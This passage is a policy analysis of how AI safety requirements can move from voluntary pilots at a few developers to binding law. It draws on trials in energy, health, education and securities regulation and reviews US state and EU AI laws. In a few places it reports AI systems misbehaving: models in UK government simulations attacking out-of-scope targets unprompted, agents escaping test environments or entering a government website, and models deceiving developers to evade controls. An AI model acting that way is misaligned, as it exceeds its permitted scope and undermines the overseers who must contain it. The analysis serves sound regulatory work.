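All the developers in the 2026 pilots agreed to take part, so the calculation for a random five overstates the chance of including a developer with a problem. A company that knows its containment is weak, or that treats its safety staff badly, has a reason to decline. If just one developer has a serious problem and there is a one in four chance that it joins, the pilot misses it 75 percent of the time. In the worst case, three developers have the problem and all three stay out. The chance of that is 1 in 56 in a random draw, but it could happen every time when developers choose whether to join.

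A large series of energy-saving trials shows how much this kind of selection can distort a result. Opower, an American company, worked with electricity suppliers to send households a letter comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 randomised trials of these letters, involving 8.6 million households. It uses detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101.

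The later sites saved an average of 1.26 percent of electricity use. Allcott's two methods adjusted for differences between the households but still overestimated the average by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about a third and a half. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The predictions for individual sites had no correlation with the actual results.

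The early sites were unusual in ways that affected the savings. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many suppliers also began with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save. Opower's founders had approached 50 to 100 suppliers to get the first ten.

Selection can also make a pilot look worse than the later programme. As Allcott points out, an organisation willing to try new things may already have several effective programmes, so one more adds little. Anthropic and OpenAI already had internal monitoring and some outside review before their autumn agreements. Embedded evaluators might find many more weaknesses at a developer with neither, although that developer might also be slower to fix them. Opower's letters were harmless and its trials measured savings, so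 a regulator cannot use them to predict whether an AI pilot would look better or worse than the later programme. But they show that results from ten well-run trials with half a million participants can mispredict the results of the next hundred.

Pilots may still be useful. Allcott found that randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. A regulator might similarly learn more about a sixth developer from a careful study of five others than from a crude before-and-after comparison at the sixth.

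Surgery offers a closer parallel to a risky evaluation. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck was relatively effective, but only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials. In a 1998 study described by Allcott, Wennberg and colleagues found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients and hospitals, drugs might have been the better choice. The danger of the operation depended on who performed it. Running a model safely with its safeguards off also depends on skill, so a regulator that tried this only at the most careful developers could underestimate the risk at others.

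### When participation stops being compulsory

Researchers can rarely see how the firms that decline to take part would have behaved. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, provided an exception when it changed how it paid hospitals for hip and knee replacements. Instead of a separate payment for each service, a hospital received one fixed sum for the operation and related care. The sample was 171 metropolitan areas, according to *Voluntary Regulation*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies.

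The reform began as a five-year randomised trial, and hospitals assigned to the new payment had to take part. After two years, the government let half of these hospitals choose. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, could therefore compare each hospital's choice with its earlier behaviour under compulsion. Two kinds of hospital were more likely to stay:

- those that could raise their revenue without changing anything, for instance because their costs were already below the fixed sum;
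- those that had changed their behaviour most when they had to take part.

Both kinds of developer could volunteer for an AI pilot, and they would distort its results in opposite directions. A developer that already admits outside evaluators can volunteer without changing much, and a pilot full of such companies would make the requirement appear to change almost nothing. A developer that expects to improve a lot might volunteer for that reason, and the pilot would then overstate the benefit. The regulator therefore cannot correct for volunteering just by discounting good results.

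Einav and colleagues estimated that the voluntary scheme reduced social welfare because it transferred money inefficiently to hospitals, though a better design could have avoided much of this. That finding has little bearing on AI pilots that pay developers nothing, but the evidence that self-interest guides participation is more relevant. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives*, which covers another voluntary Medicare reform, found that hospitals were more likely to join if they stood to gain more from the payment formula. For an AI developer, the gain might be a good reputation or influence over the eventual law.

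The order of events at Medicare was also unusually helpful because participation was compulsory first, so Einav and colleagues could see how those that later refused had responded to compulsion. AI pilots are starting with volunteers, so nobody will know how the other developers respond to compulsion until some of them are subject to it.

### Extra effort and a different operator

A developer that is typical of the industry can also behave differently during the pilot. For decades, China has tested policies in selected places before adopting them nationally. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these experiments since 1980. More than 80 percent took place in areas that were better off than the rest. Politicians' incentives explained nearly half of this pattern. For example, local leaders with good promotion prospects were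 more likely to take part.

During an experiment, local governments spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area under trial. They did not spend this extra money when the policy went national. Wang and Yang also found that the central government did not fully allow for such advantages. If a test area received a windfall from land sales during the experiment, the policy was significantly more likely to become national, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), reports the same pattern of favourable sites, extra effort and misreading by the central government.

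An AI developer has reasons to make a pilot go well. It can give the evaluators its most helpful engineers and answer requests within hours because executives are watching. A company that wants to prevent a law has the opposite incentive and could make the process look slow and expensive. Results can also change by chance, for reasons unrelated to the requirement. For example, incidents may fall because a pilot developer raises several billion dollars and doubles its security staff during the year. The regulator should record staffing and budgets throughout the pilot so that it can at least see when this has happened.

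Chinese local governments differ from AI companies in many ways, and a 5 percent rise in spending is modest. Wang and Yang also cite research that found little favourable selection among the American states that lead policy innovations, and little site selection bias in a set of trials of cash payments and small loans. The regulator therefore has to check each pilot for favourable selection and extra effort.

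The organisation that runs the programme can matter as much as the participants. Kenya tested hiring extra teachers on fixed-term contracts in a randomised trial at 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*. An international charity employed some of the teachers and the government employed others on identical contracts. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) found that the charity's teachers significantly raised pupils' test scores, while the government's teachers had no effect.

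Measurable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. J-PAL attributes the government's failure to political resistance and weak administration. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, in *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier version of the study, also pointed to practical constraints and to political forces that the expansion itself triggered. Some contract features had worked better than others under both employers, but the government did not adopt the better ones outside the trial.

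In the AI pilots, small specialist nonprofits such as METR and Apollo do much of the work. A general requirement might instead rely on a government agency, or on consulting firms with hundreds of new recruits. The Kenyan result suggests that the regulator should not assume those organisations would find what METR found, even if they sign the same agreement and follow the same instructions. It does not show that a government always does the work worse. A public agency can compel a company to hand over records, which a nonprofit cannot, and CAISI has already tested unreleased models many times. The NRC avoided this difficulty in 1999 by using its own inspectors for both the pilot and the later programme.

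### The Pre-Cert pilot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already tried to develop a new system of software oversight with a handful of companies. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. Developers may want to update such software every few weeks, but Congress created the FDA's system in 1976 for physical devices that change slowly. In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification Pilot Program (Pre-Cert) to see whether it could assess a company's general practices and then review each product less closely or not at all.

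The FDA's official notice, *Fostering Medical Innovation* (2017), offered up to nine places in the agency's digital health pilot. The FDA wanted a broad mix of small and large companies, with low-risk and high-risk products, but every applicant needed an existing record of high-quality software development. Brennan (2017), in *Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot*, reported 103 applicants. The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

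This group was reasonable for learning how good companies build software, but poorly suited to testing whether the assessment could distinguish weak companies from strong ones. The FDA could have approved of all nine without learning whether it would have caught a company that looked respectable on paper but tested its products badly. An AI pilot restricted to developers with strong safety teams would have the same limitation.

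Early results looked promising. In 2019 FDA staff took products that the agency had already reviewed and judged them again using mock versions of the new documents. According to FDA's *Software Precertification Program 2019 Mid-Year Update* (2019), the reviewers generally thought they could reach a decision on this basis. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report, was much less favourable and described several obstacles:

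- With only nine companies, and with formal use of the new approach limited to one legal route for new types of device, few products were available to test.
- Any special rules the FDA set for a pilot product would also have applied to equivalent products from companies outside the pilot.
- The FDA could not require information beyond what existing law already demanded. The companies volunteered a lot of it, but in forms that were hard to compare.
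- The early assessments had no criteria fixed in advance, so their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

The limit of nine was set for legal rather than statistical reasons. A footnote in the report cites the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires American agencies to get approval before asking ten or more people or organisations identical questions.

The FDA had also hoped that one assessment of a company could replace much of the review of its products. It concluded that a company assessment would not be enough for all moderate-risk devices, because their security and clinical performance needed separate review. Brief summaries of a company's assessment were the least useful, especially to reviewers who had not taken part in the pilot, and raised more questions than they answered. Legislators reading a heavily redacted evaluation of an AI developer would have a similar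 problem.

After five years, the FDA had identified 250 measures of software quality and learned how modern developers test and update their products, but it declared the approach impractical under existing law and said a new system would need legislation. By Jowell's standard, the pilot succeeded because it exposed these flaws early. The FDA also deserves credit for publishing the result. According to Wang and Yang, unsuccessful Chinese experiments usually stop expanding, and few are explicitly cancelled.

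Pre-Cert would have relaxed duties for trusted companies, whereas an AI requirement adds them. The final report does not attribute the outcome to an unrepresentative choice of companies. The pilot had too few cases and too little legal authority for the FDA to properly test whether its results applied to the rest of the industry. Every product also went through the normal review, which protected patients but prevented the pilot from showing whether products approved by the new route would have been as safe.

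### When every developer is bound

Some effects of a requirement, such as a shortage of skilled evaluators, appear only when it covers every developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot uses the 30 best evaluators at five developers and they find 60 percent of the serious weaknesses. Three more developers would need another 18 evaluators, who are less experienced and find only 30 percent. The average across all eight developers would then be about 49 percent, even though the requirement was the same.

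Spreading the best evaluators more evenly would not raise that average if results depended only on individual skill, and it would leave the original five developers worse off than in the pilot. Training more evaluators would raise it, but would take time. A regulator could learn more about this limit by staffing one pilot team with new recruits and comparing its findings with those of an experienced team on the same target.

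Full coverage also changes competition, which could make the requirement safer. When five developers have to wait three weeks for an evaluation and three rivals do not, each of the five may lose customers, so it has a reason to hurry the evaluators or release the model as soon as they leave. Once all eight have to wait, each loses less from the delay, so the pilot would exaggerate the pressure to rush under full coverage.

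But the pressure might return in another form. If there are too few evaluators, the developer that gets the first appointment can release its model first, so companies will compete for appointments and may ask for narrower tests. Volunteers also gain some goodwill by giving outside evaluators access, which they lose when everyone has to do it. Foreign rivals may remain free to release whenever they like. These effects follow from the companies' incentives, but nobody has measured their size, and a pilot with only some developers cannot measure their combined effect.

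Volunteers have little reason to evade a requirement, because they can refuse to join or negotiate the terms. A legal requirement would give some companies a reason to evade it. A developer could train a model with slightly less computing power than the legal threshold, do risky work through a foreign subsidiary, or exploit the exclusions in an access agreement. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic are not allowed to see legally privileged material. This exclusion is sensible and there is no sign that Anthropic misuses it, but under a law, a less cooperative company could copy its lawyers on every awkward safety discussion and claim privilege.

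The regulator can look for evasion before it extends the rule. It could ask all developers, including those outside the pilot, to report training runs down to a tenth of the threshold. A cluster of runs just below the threshold would be suspicious, but with eight developers it might consist of only two or three runs, and some of those might have an innocent explanation.

### Next year's models

If all eight developers took part, the pilot could not miss any, so the calculation for a random five would be irrelevant. The regulator would know how the requirement had worked with that year's models. But a law applies to later models, which cannot be in the sample.

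When the NRC extended its new oversight system in 2000, the country's reactors were largely the same as during the pilot. AI models change much faster. METR measures progress by the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months for a stricter version, which requires the model to succeed 80 percent of the time.

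Even at one doubling every four months, models would handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year pilot as at the start. If the government then took six months to write the rule, models would handle tasks about 23 times as long by the time it finished. METR can no longer reliably track this growth with its own tests, because it considers measurements above 16 hours untrustworthy.

Scores on other tests have risen even more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The two results were about six months apart, roughly the length of the NRC's pilot.

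One of AISI's tests comes closer than either measure to showing how dangerous a model is. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, it recorded how often models attacked targets outside the permitted area without being asked to. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and a pre-release version of Astra in 29.2 percent. A regulator who had tested containment with Sol would have faced more than four times as many attempts from its successor.

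A result may not hold for later models, but the regulator cannot assume that risk always rises. Later models can also be safer in some respects, as Anthropic's incidents suggested.

If a pilot shows that evaluators can get security clearance within a month, or that both sides can agree on what to redact, a new model will probably not change this. But evidence about whether a sealed network holds, whether a monitor catches bad behaviour or whether a test brings out a dangerous ability depends directly on the model, so it may be out of date before the evaluators publish it.

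### When a shared cause is enough

A regulator can learn something about the rest of the industry from five developers, because a result can carry over for reasons unrelated to the size of the sample. Engineers, for example, can usually learn whether a car model protects its driver by crashing one or two cars, because every car of that model has the same frame and is subject to the same physics.

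AI testing has similar cases. Once Anthropic and Irregular knew that a test environment had an open internet connection, they had good reason to suspect that other developers using it were exposed, whatever their size or location and whether or not they had volunteered for anything. Similarly, if thieves can break into an evaluator's own computers, that weakness puts each developer the evaluator works with at risk.

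Allcott states more formally when a result carries over. Let τ_s(x) be the average effect at site *s* on people with characteristics *x*. A prediction from one site to another requires the effect to be the same at both for people with the same characteristics:

τ_s′(x) = τ_s″(x)

He considers this rarely plausible in practice, because sites usually differ in how they carry out the programme or in their circumstances. With a large number of sites, a weaker condition is enough. Individual sites may differ as long as the average effect at those in the study equals the average at the others:

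E[τ_s(x) | in the study] = E[τ_s(x) | outside it]

Sites picked at random are likely to represent the rest if there are many of them, because the differences between sites tend to cancel out. Five developers are too few to rely on this, even if the regulator picks them at random. To extend the result to the other three, the regulator needs a good argument that the effect is nearly the same at each developer.

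A shared cause can supply that argument under four conditions:

- The regulator can describe, step by step, how the requirement produces the effect, and the pilot has confirmed the steps.
- It knows which features of a developer those steps depend on and can check them at the developers outside the pilot.
- The pilot included developers with similar features. If every participant had a large security team, the results say little about a company with two security engineers.
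- Compulsion, full coverage and newer models leave the steps unchanged.

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Allcott knew that homes with electric heating saved more after receiving the letters, and that such homes were more common at the later sites. Adjusting for this raised the prediction from one of his two methods by about 0.24 percentage points, which moved it further from the actual result. The point about heating was correct, but the sites also differed in ways that the household data did not capture, and those differences mattered more. An AI regulator could likewise compare every developer's security but overlook how freely their staff speak to outsiders.

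Results from a few developers are a fairly good guide to the risk that an evaluator leaks a model's secrets, if the same evaluator works at every developer with the same computers and rules. The risk then depends mainly on the evaluator's security, which the regulator can test directly. Results are a poor guide to staff candour, which depends on each company's managers and on what happens to someone who reports a problem. The prospect of a penalty could also change it suddenly. Containment falls in between. Any model could use an open connection, but a sealed network that contained one model may not contain a more capable one.

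Bad results also carry over to other developers more easily than good ones. If an attacker steals a model through an evaluator's account at one developer, every developer that uses the same kind of account has to assume it is vulnerable. A year without such a theft is much weaker evidence that the others are safe, since perhaps nobody tried. The regulator could therefore act on a serious fault found at a single developer, but it should ask for more evidence before concluding from a clean result that the other seven are safe.

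## Ways to move from a pilot to a general rule

After a pilot runs for a year without problems at five developers, a regulator may want more evidence before it binds the other three. It could rely on volunteers and then ask for a law, compel selected developers to take part, bind all developers at once but start some duties later, or draw lots for the order in which developers enter. The argument for extending a requirement assumes that the pilot developers complied, that risk among them did not rise, that the other developers resemble them, and that extending the requirement changes nothing else. Each route supports some of these assumptions better than others.

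| Route | Premise it supports best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pilot, then a law | Developers can comply | The volunteers may not resemble the rest |
| Compulsory pilot at selected developers | The others resemble them, if the regulator chooses by lot | The requirement still covers only part of the industry |
| Law for all, with later duties or penalties | Extension changes nothing else, because the regulator can watch full coverage directly | Nobody is left for comparison |
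| Random order of entry | Risk did not rise | Rare incidents give it little to work with |

A voluntary pilot is the quickest to start, because it needs no legislation and both sides can change the terms as they learn. The AI pilots of 2026 were voluntary.

A compulsory pilot lets the regulator see how developers that would not have volunteered behave, and whether their staff still speak freely when penalties apply. Medicare's trial of new payments for hip and knee replacements was compulsory at first. The regulator needs legal power to require only some companies to take part, and a developer that has to wait for evaluators while its rivals release their models will object, with some justification. The selection is easier to defend if companies are chosen at random rather than picked by the regulator.

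Legislators regulating AI have mostly passed laws that apply to everyone, with duties that take effect on different dates. Covering everyone shows whether there are enough evaluators, but it removes the comparison group, as it did when the NRC extended its oversight system in 2000. The order of the duties can make up for some of this loss. If developers have to start reporting incidents a year before audits begin, the regulator has a baseline for judging the audits' effect.

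### Drawing lots for the order of entry

In a *stepped-wedge design*, every participant eventually comes under the new arrangement, each starting at a randomly assigned time. Researchers in the Gambia used this design in the 1980s to introduce hepatitis B vaccination, with local vaccination teams starting in random order. It suits a government that intends to cover everyone but cannot start everywhere at once.

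Eight AI developers could enter in four pairs, one pair each quarter, after a first quarter without the requirement:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Free | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Second pair | Free | Free | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Third pair | Free | Free | Free | Bound | Bound |
| Fourth pair | Free | Free | Free | Free | Bound |

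The number of possible orders is 8!/(2!)⁴, or 40,320/16, which is 2,520. The regulator can use these orders for a *randomisation test*. If the requirement had no effect, the developers would have had the same incidents in the same quarters whatever order the lots had produced. The regulator counts the incidents at developers that were bound at the time, calculates what the count would have been under each of the 2,520 orders, and checks how unusual the real count is. If only 50 orders give a count at least as high as the real one, the chance of such a result when the requirement has no effect is 50/2,520, or about 2 percent.

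The test is valid even with only eight developers. It doesn't require a baseline from earlier years or an assumption that the developers are alike. If models become more dangerous everywhere during the trial, the change affects developers with and without the requirement in the same months, so the regulator will not mistake it for an effect of the requirement.

But a valid test can still be weak. If nobody has an incident, all 2,520 orders give the same count and the test is uninformative. If the trial's only incident occurs in the second quarter, at one of the first two developers bound by the requirement, the result could easily be chance, because a quarter of the orders put that developer in the first pair. Two incidents that quarter, one at each bound developer, would be stronger evidence, because only 90 of the orders, or 3.6 percent, put both developers in the first pair. The same two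 incidents a quarter later, when the requirement binds four developers, would be weak evidence, because 21 percent of the orders put both developers among those four.

Suppose incidents are somewhat more frequent, at 0.5 a year per developer as in the earlier example, and the requirement doubles that rate. The pilot has five developer-years with the requirement and five without it, so the regulator would expect five incidents with it and 2.5 without. Even a simpler test, which assumes that rates do not drift over time, would detect the doubling only about 12 percent of the time. The randomisation test uses fewer incidents, because those in the first and last quarters count the same under every order.

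Near misses are more useful here too. If each developer has 20 a year and the requirement has no effect, the trial would produce about 100 in quarters when the requirement applies and 100 in quarters when it does not. That is enough to rule out a rise of more than about 26 percent, assuming the events are independent and rates do not drift over time.

The regulator has to choose this design, in which lots decide the order of entry, before the pilot starts. If five of eight developers have already entered as volunteers, lots can decide the order of only the remaining three. Those three can enter one at a time in six orders, so even if the requirements had no effect, the most extreme result would occur by chance at least one time in six.

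Drawing lots could also put the developer with the weakest containment last, leaving it without the requirement for a year. The regulator could reserve a place in the first pair for the developer it is most worried about. That would leave 630 possible orders, which is still plenty, provided the test uses only those.

Leakage between the groups is harder to fix. If evaluators find a fault in a test environment that several developers use, they should warn all of them at once, because withholding the warning to protect the experiment would be indefensible. But the warning also makes the developers still outside the requirement safer, so the requirement appears less useful than it is.

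### Regulation SHO

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a much larger trial of a rule in the stock market. In a short sale, a trader sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Since 1938, *price tests* had restricted short sales of many American shares while their price was falling, to stop short sellers from driving it down further. The SEC wanted to know whether the tests still did any good.

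In May 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended short-sale price tests under Regulation SHO for nearly 1,000 companies, about a third of the Russell 3000 share index. It ranked the companies on each exchange by trading volume and took every third one, which is close to a random draw. The other two-thirds kept the tests and served as the comparison group.

The SEC's Office of Economic Analysis (2007) found in *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO Pilot* that suspending the tests changed how traders carried out short sales but did not, on balance, harm market quality. The SEC abolished the tests for all shares in July 2007.

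In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC temporarily banned short sales of financial companies' shares. In February 2010 it adopted a new permanent restriction, which applies when a share's price has fallen by at least 10 percent in a day. For the rest of that day and the next, traders may sell the share short only at a price above the best current bid. Traders did not have to comply until February 2011, more than three and a half years after the repeal.

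The pilot took place in a fairly calm market, and the SEC then needed a rule for a panic. None of this shows that the pilot measured the effect wrongly or that the repeal made the crisis worse. The thousand companies in the pilot provided good evidence about differences between companies, but they all traded in the same market in the same two years, so they provided almost no evidence about how the rule works in a crisis. Observing eight AI developers for a year has the same problem, with far fewer participants.

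The SEC's trial may also have missed effects of full coverage. In *Potential Pilot Problems*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020) argue that comparing pilot shares with the rest overlooks spillovers. For example, a trader who sells a whole basket of shares short may trade differently once the tests no longer apply to any of them.

The 2010 restriction suggests one way to deal with changing conditions. It takes effect automatically when a share's price falls sharply. An AI requirement could similarly become stricter when a model passes a stated threshold of ability, without a new pilot or law. Such a trigger responds to the danger a model poses, so the regulator would still need separate evidence that the stricter duties work.

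### Laws that start in stages

By November 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws that phase in duties on frontier developers. Later stages begin on fixed dates, whether or not the earlier ones have gone well.

| Law or proposal | First stage | Later stage | Planned review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | No major new duty | By 1 January 2027, then yearly: advice on whom the law should cover |
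| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027: frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | The regulator may add reporting duties | None reported |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027: registration, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2028: frameworks and yearly independent audits | By 1 January 2029, then yearly: report with any recommended changes |
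| EU, AI Act | 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026: fines; 2 August 2027: models already on sale before the duties began | The Commission reviews the Act periodically |
| Australia | No date yet | No date yet | Consultation first |

California's law came into force on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) confirms. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. From 2027, the state's emergency office must produce a yearly anonymised report on serious incidents. The Department of Technology must advise on whether the definitions still fit the companies at the frontier, but only the legislature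 can change them.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027 to give developers more time, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Paypers reports that large developers must register through a new portal by 1 January. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority, which the regulator may use to consider further reporting duties, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York can therefore correct some faults faster than California, where even a small change to the definitions requires a new law.

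Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's bill originally included an audit requirement but dropped it after fierce opposition, while California added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept its requirement, and under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the later date gives them time to build compliance programmes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also dates the framework duty to 2028.

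The section on incident reports has no later start date, so it should apply from the start of 2027. Illinois will then have a year of reports before the audits begin, which allows a before-and-after comparison. But the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow to cover many precursors. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts without an injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Many of the test escapes of 2026 would probably fall outside this definition, so a year with no reports would not show that no such events had occurred.

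The Illinois auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. They are entitled to unredacted material, but the state receives a redacted audit report. State officials will therefore learn whether audits are workable, but much less about whether they reduce risk.

The penalties will also limit what anyone can learn from these laws. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers may behave quite differently under such fines than they would if an evaluator could delay a release.

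In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the power to enforce them. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that companies can comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate new frontier models, unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance another way. Comparing the unenforced year with the following one could show how much cooperation depends on fines, although the models will also have changed.

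Australia is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory duties for frontier developers, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft bill, start date or threshold yet. The announcement followed a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. The government accepted the review's recommendation to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Such protections matter for any pilot that relies on reports of near misses, because a developer that expects a fine for each report has a reason to report fewer.

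The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Obernolte put forward in July, would phase duties in more carefully. The government would have 180 days to write the main rules. After one year, large developers would have to register, follow a published framework and hire a compliance auditor. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate. That duty would begin one year after the government first licenses an organisation with capacity to take on the work.

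Tying the start to the supply of evaluators is a good idea, because a shortage is one of the main dangers of extending a requirement. But as written, one licensed organisation with room for one client could start the clock for every developer in the group. A better condition would compare the number of evaluators with the number of developers they have to cover. The bill also lets the government raise the thresholds by regulation, which would release companies from the duties. It doesn't let the government lower them, so covering smaller developers would take another act of Congress even if experience with the largest went well. The bill's definition of an incident is better than Illinois's for counting precursors, since it covers any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

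CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and argues that their experiments should inform federal law. These experiments can show which duties are workable and which provoke enough opposition to fail, but they are poor tests of whether the duties improve safety. Nearly the same companies fall under all of the laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states and everywhere else. Comparing the states therefore cannot show what would have happened without the duties. According to CSIS, the laws that passed were also the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does, so their smooth introduction would be weak evidence about a stricter requirement.

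### The cost of waiting

Even a good pilot takes time, and the developers outside it remain free in the meantime. The best case for running one first goes like this:

1. Nobody yet knows how to write the requirement well.
2. A badly written requirement can increase risk.
3. A pilot would expose its faults.
4. Faults are much harder to correct once they are in a law.

Therefore the government should run a pilot before it legislates.

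The premise about ignorance is well supported for embedded evaluators, since the companies and METR were still negotiating redactions and access in the autumn of 2026. The break-ins during cyber evaluations show that a carelessly designed testing requirement could do harm. A pilot would probably expose procedural faults, such as an access agreement that hides the records evaluators need, but it would probably miss a small rise in the chance of a catastrophe. Whether the last premise holds depends on the law. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) predicts that California's early design choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, which is a reason to take care over the first version.

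The best case for binding everyone now is also strong:

1. Developers outside a pilot could cause serious harm while it runs.
2. The requirement would make that harm less likely.
3. Models change so fast that the pilot's results will be out of date when the law arrives.
4. Legislators can correct a law as they learn.

Therefore the government should not wait.

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that developers can cause harm while a pilot runs. The requirement would plausibly prevent some of that harm, but the pilot is partly meant to find out whether it would. Evidence about containment can go out of date quickly because it depends on the model, but this is much less true of evidence about contracts and security clearances. A law written for this year's models can also go out of date as fast as a pilot can.

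The two arguments differ most on how quickly a bad law can be fixed. As an invented example, suppose each of eight developers has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year. A good requirement lowers this to 0.8 percent, and a bad one raises it to 1.1 percent. The government can apply the requirement to all eight now, or to five now and the other three a year later.

If the requirement is good, waiting leaves three developers without it for a year, which adds 0.006 accidents on average. If it is bad, binding everyone now adds 0.003 accidents at those three developers in the first year, and another 0.016 across all eight if legislators need two more years to fix a fault that the pilot would have revealed in time. In that case, waiting is better if the requirement has more than about a 24 percent chance of being bad.

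If a regulator could repair the rule six months after the first year, that figure would rise to about 46 percent, so the government could legislate with much more doubt about the details. With the slow repair and a pilot with only an even chance of finding the fault, it would be about 35 percent. The case for acting sooner is stronger when the rule can be corrected quickly or when the pilot is likely to miss the fault.

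A requirement usually contains several duties, so a government doesn't have to introduce them all in the same way. It could require every developer to report incidents and keep logs from the start, because these duties add little danger and the regulator needs the information from developers outside the pilot too. It could try the more dangerous duties, such as testing with safeguards switched off or giving outsiders access to unreleased models, at a few developers first.

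Singer and colleagues think California's SB 53 eases the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Their argument is persuasive for disclosure, but it does not settle when to require something riskier. It also works only if the law makes companies report the events that matter.

### A sequence with decisions attached

Suppose the regulator requires all eight developers to report near misses and pilots embedded evaluation at five of them. Those five normally have 100 near misses a year in total. Before the pilot begins, the developers preserve the previous year's logs, and the regulator publishes its criteria, its margin and the comparison it will make. The regulator also writes down what would trigger each later decision.

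| Decision | Example of a trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An agent under test reaches an outside system, or the five developers have 38 or more near misses in a quarter | That kind of test halts at all five the same day, until an independent panel agrees to a restart |
| Repair | Security clearance takes eight weeks, when the target was four | The pilot continues while the regulator fixes the procedure and tries it again |
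| Expand | The panel finds that every essential criterion has been met | The other three developers enter |
| Test again | A new model tries to leave its test environment twice as often as the last one | Evaluators repeat the containment tests before using the environment for that model |
| Reverse | In the first year of full coverage, thieves get into two evaluators' remote accounts | Remote access ends within days, while evaluators continue on site |

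The regulator should decide in advance which criteria block expansion if they are failed and which only call for a repair. The NRC extended its oversight system after failing four criteria and reaching no verdict on six. This was defensible for late paperwork, but a regulator that decides afterwards which failures matter can excuse any of them. For embedded evaluation, the criteria that block expansion might be that the upper limit on the rise in near misses stays below 30 percent, that no stop remains unresolved, that test environments at the three new developers pass an independent check, and that there are enough trained evaluators for all eight developers.

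With 100 near misses in the year before the pilot and 100 during it, the upper limit on the increase is about 26 percent, so the requirement passes. With 110 during the pilot, the limit is about 38 percent, and expansion has to wait. The extra ten might well be due to chance. The regulator could extend the pilot to find out, but it should not widen the margin after seeing the count.

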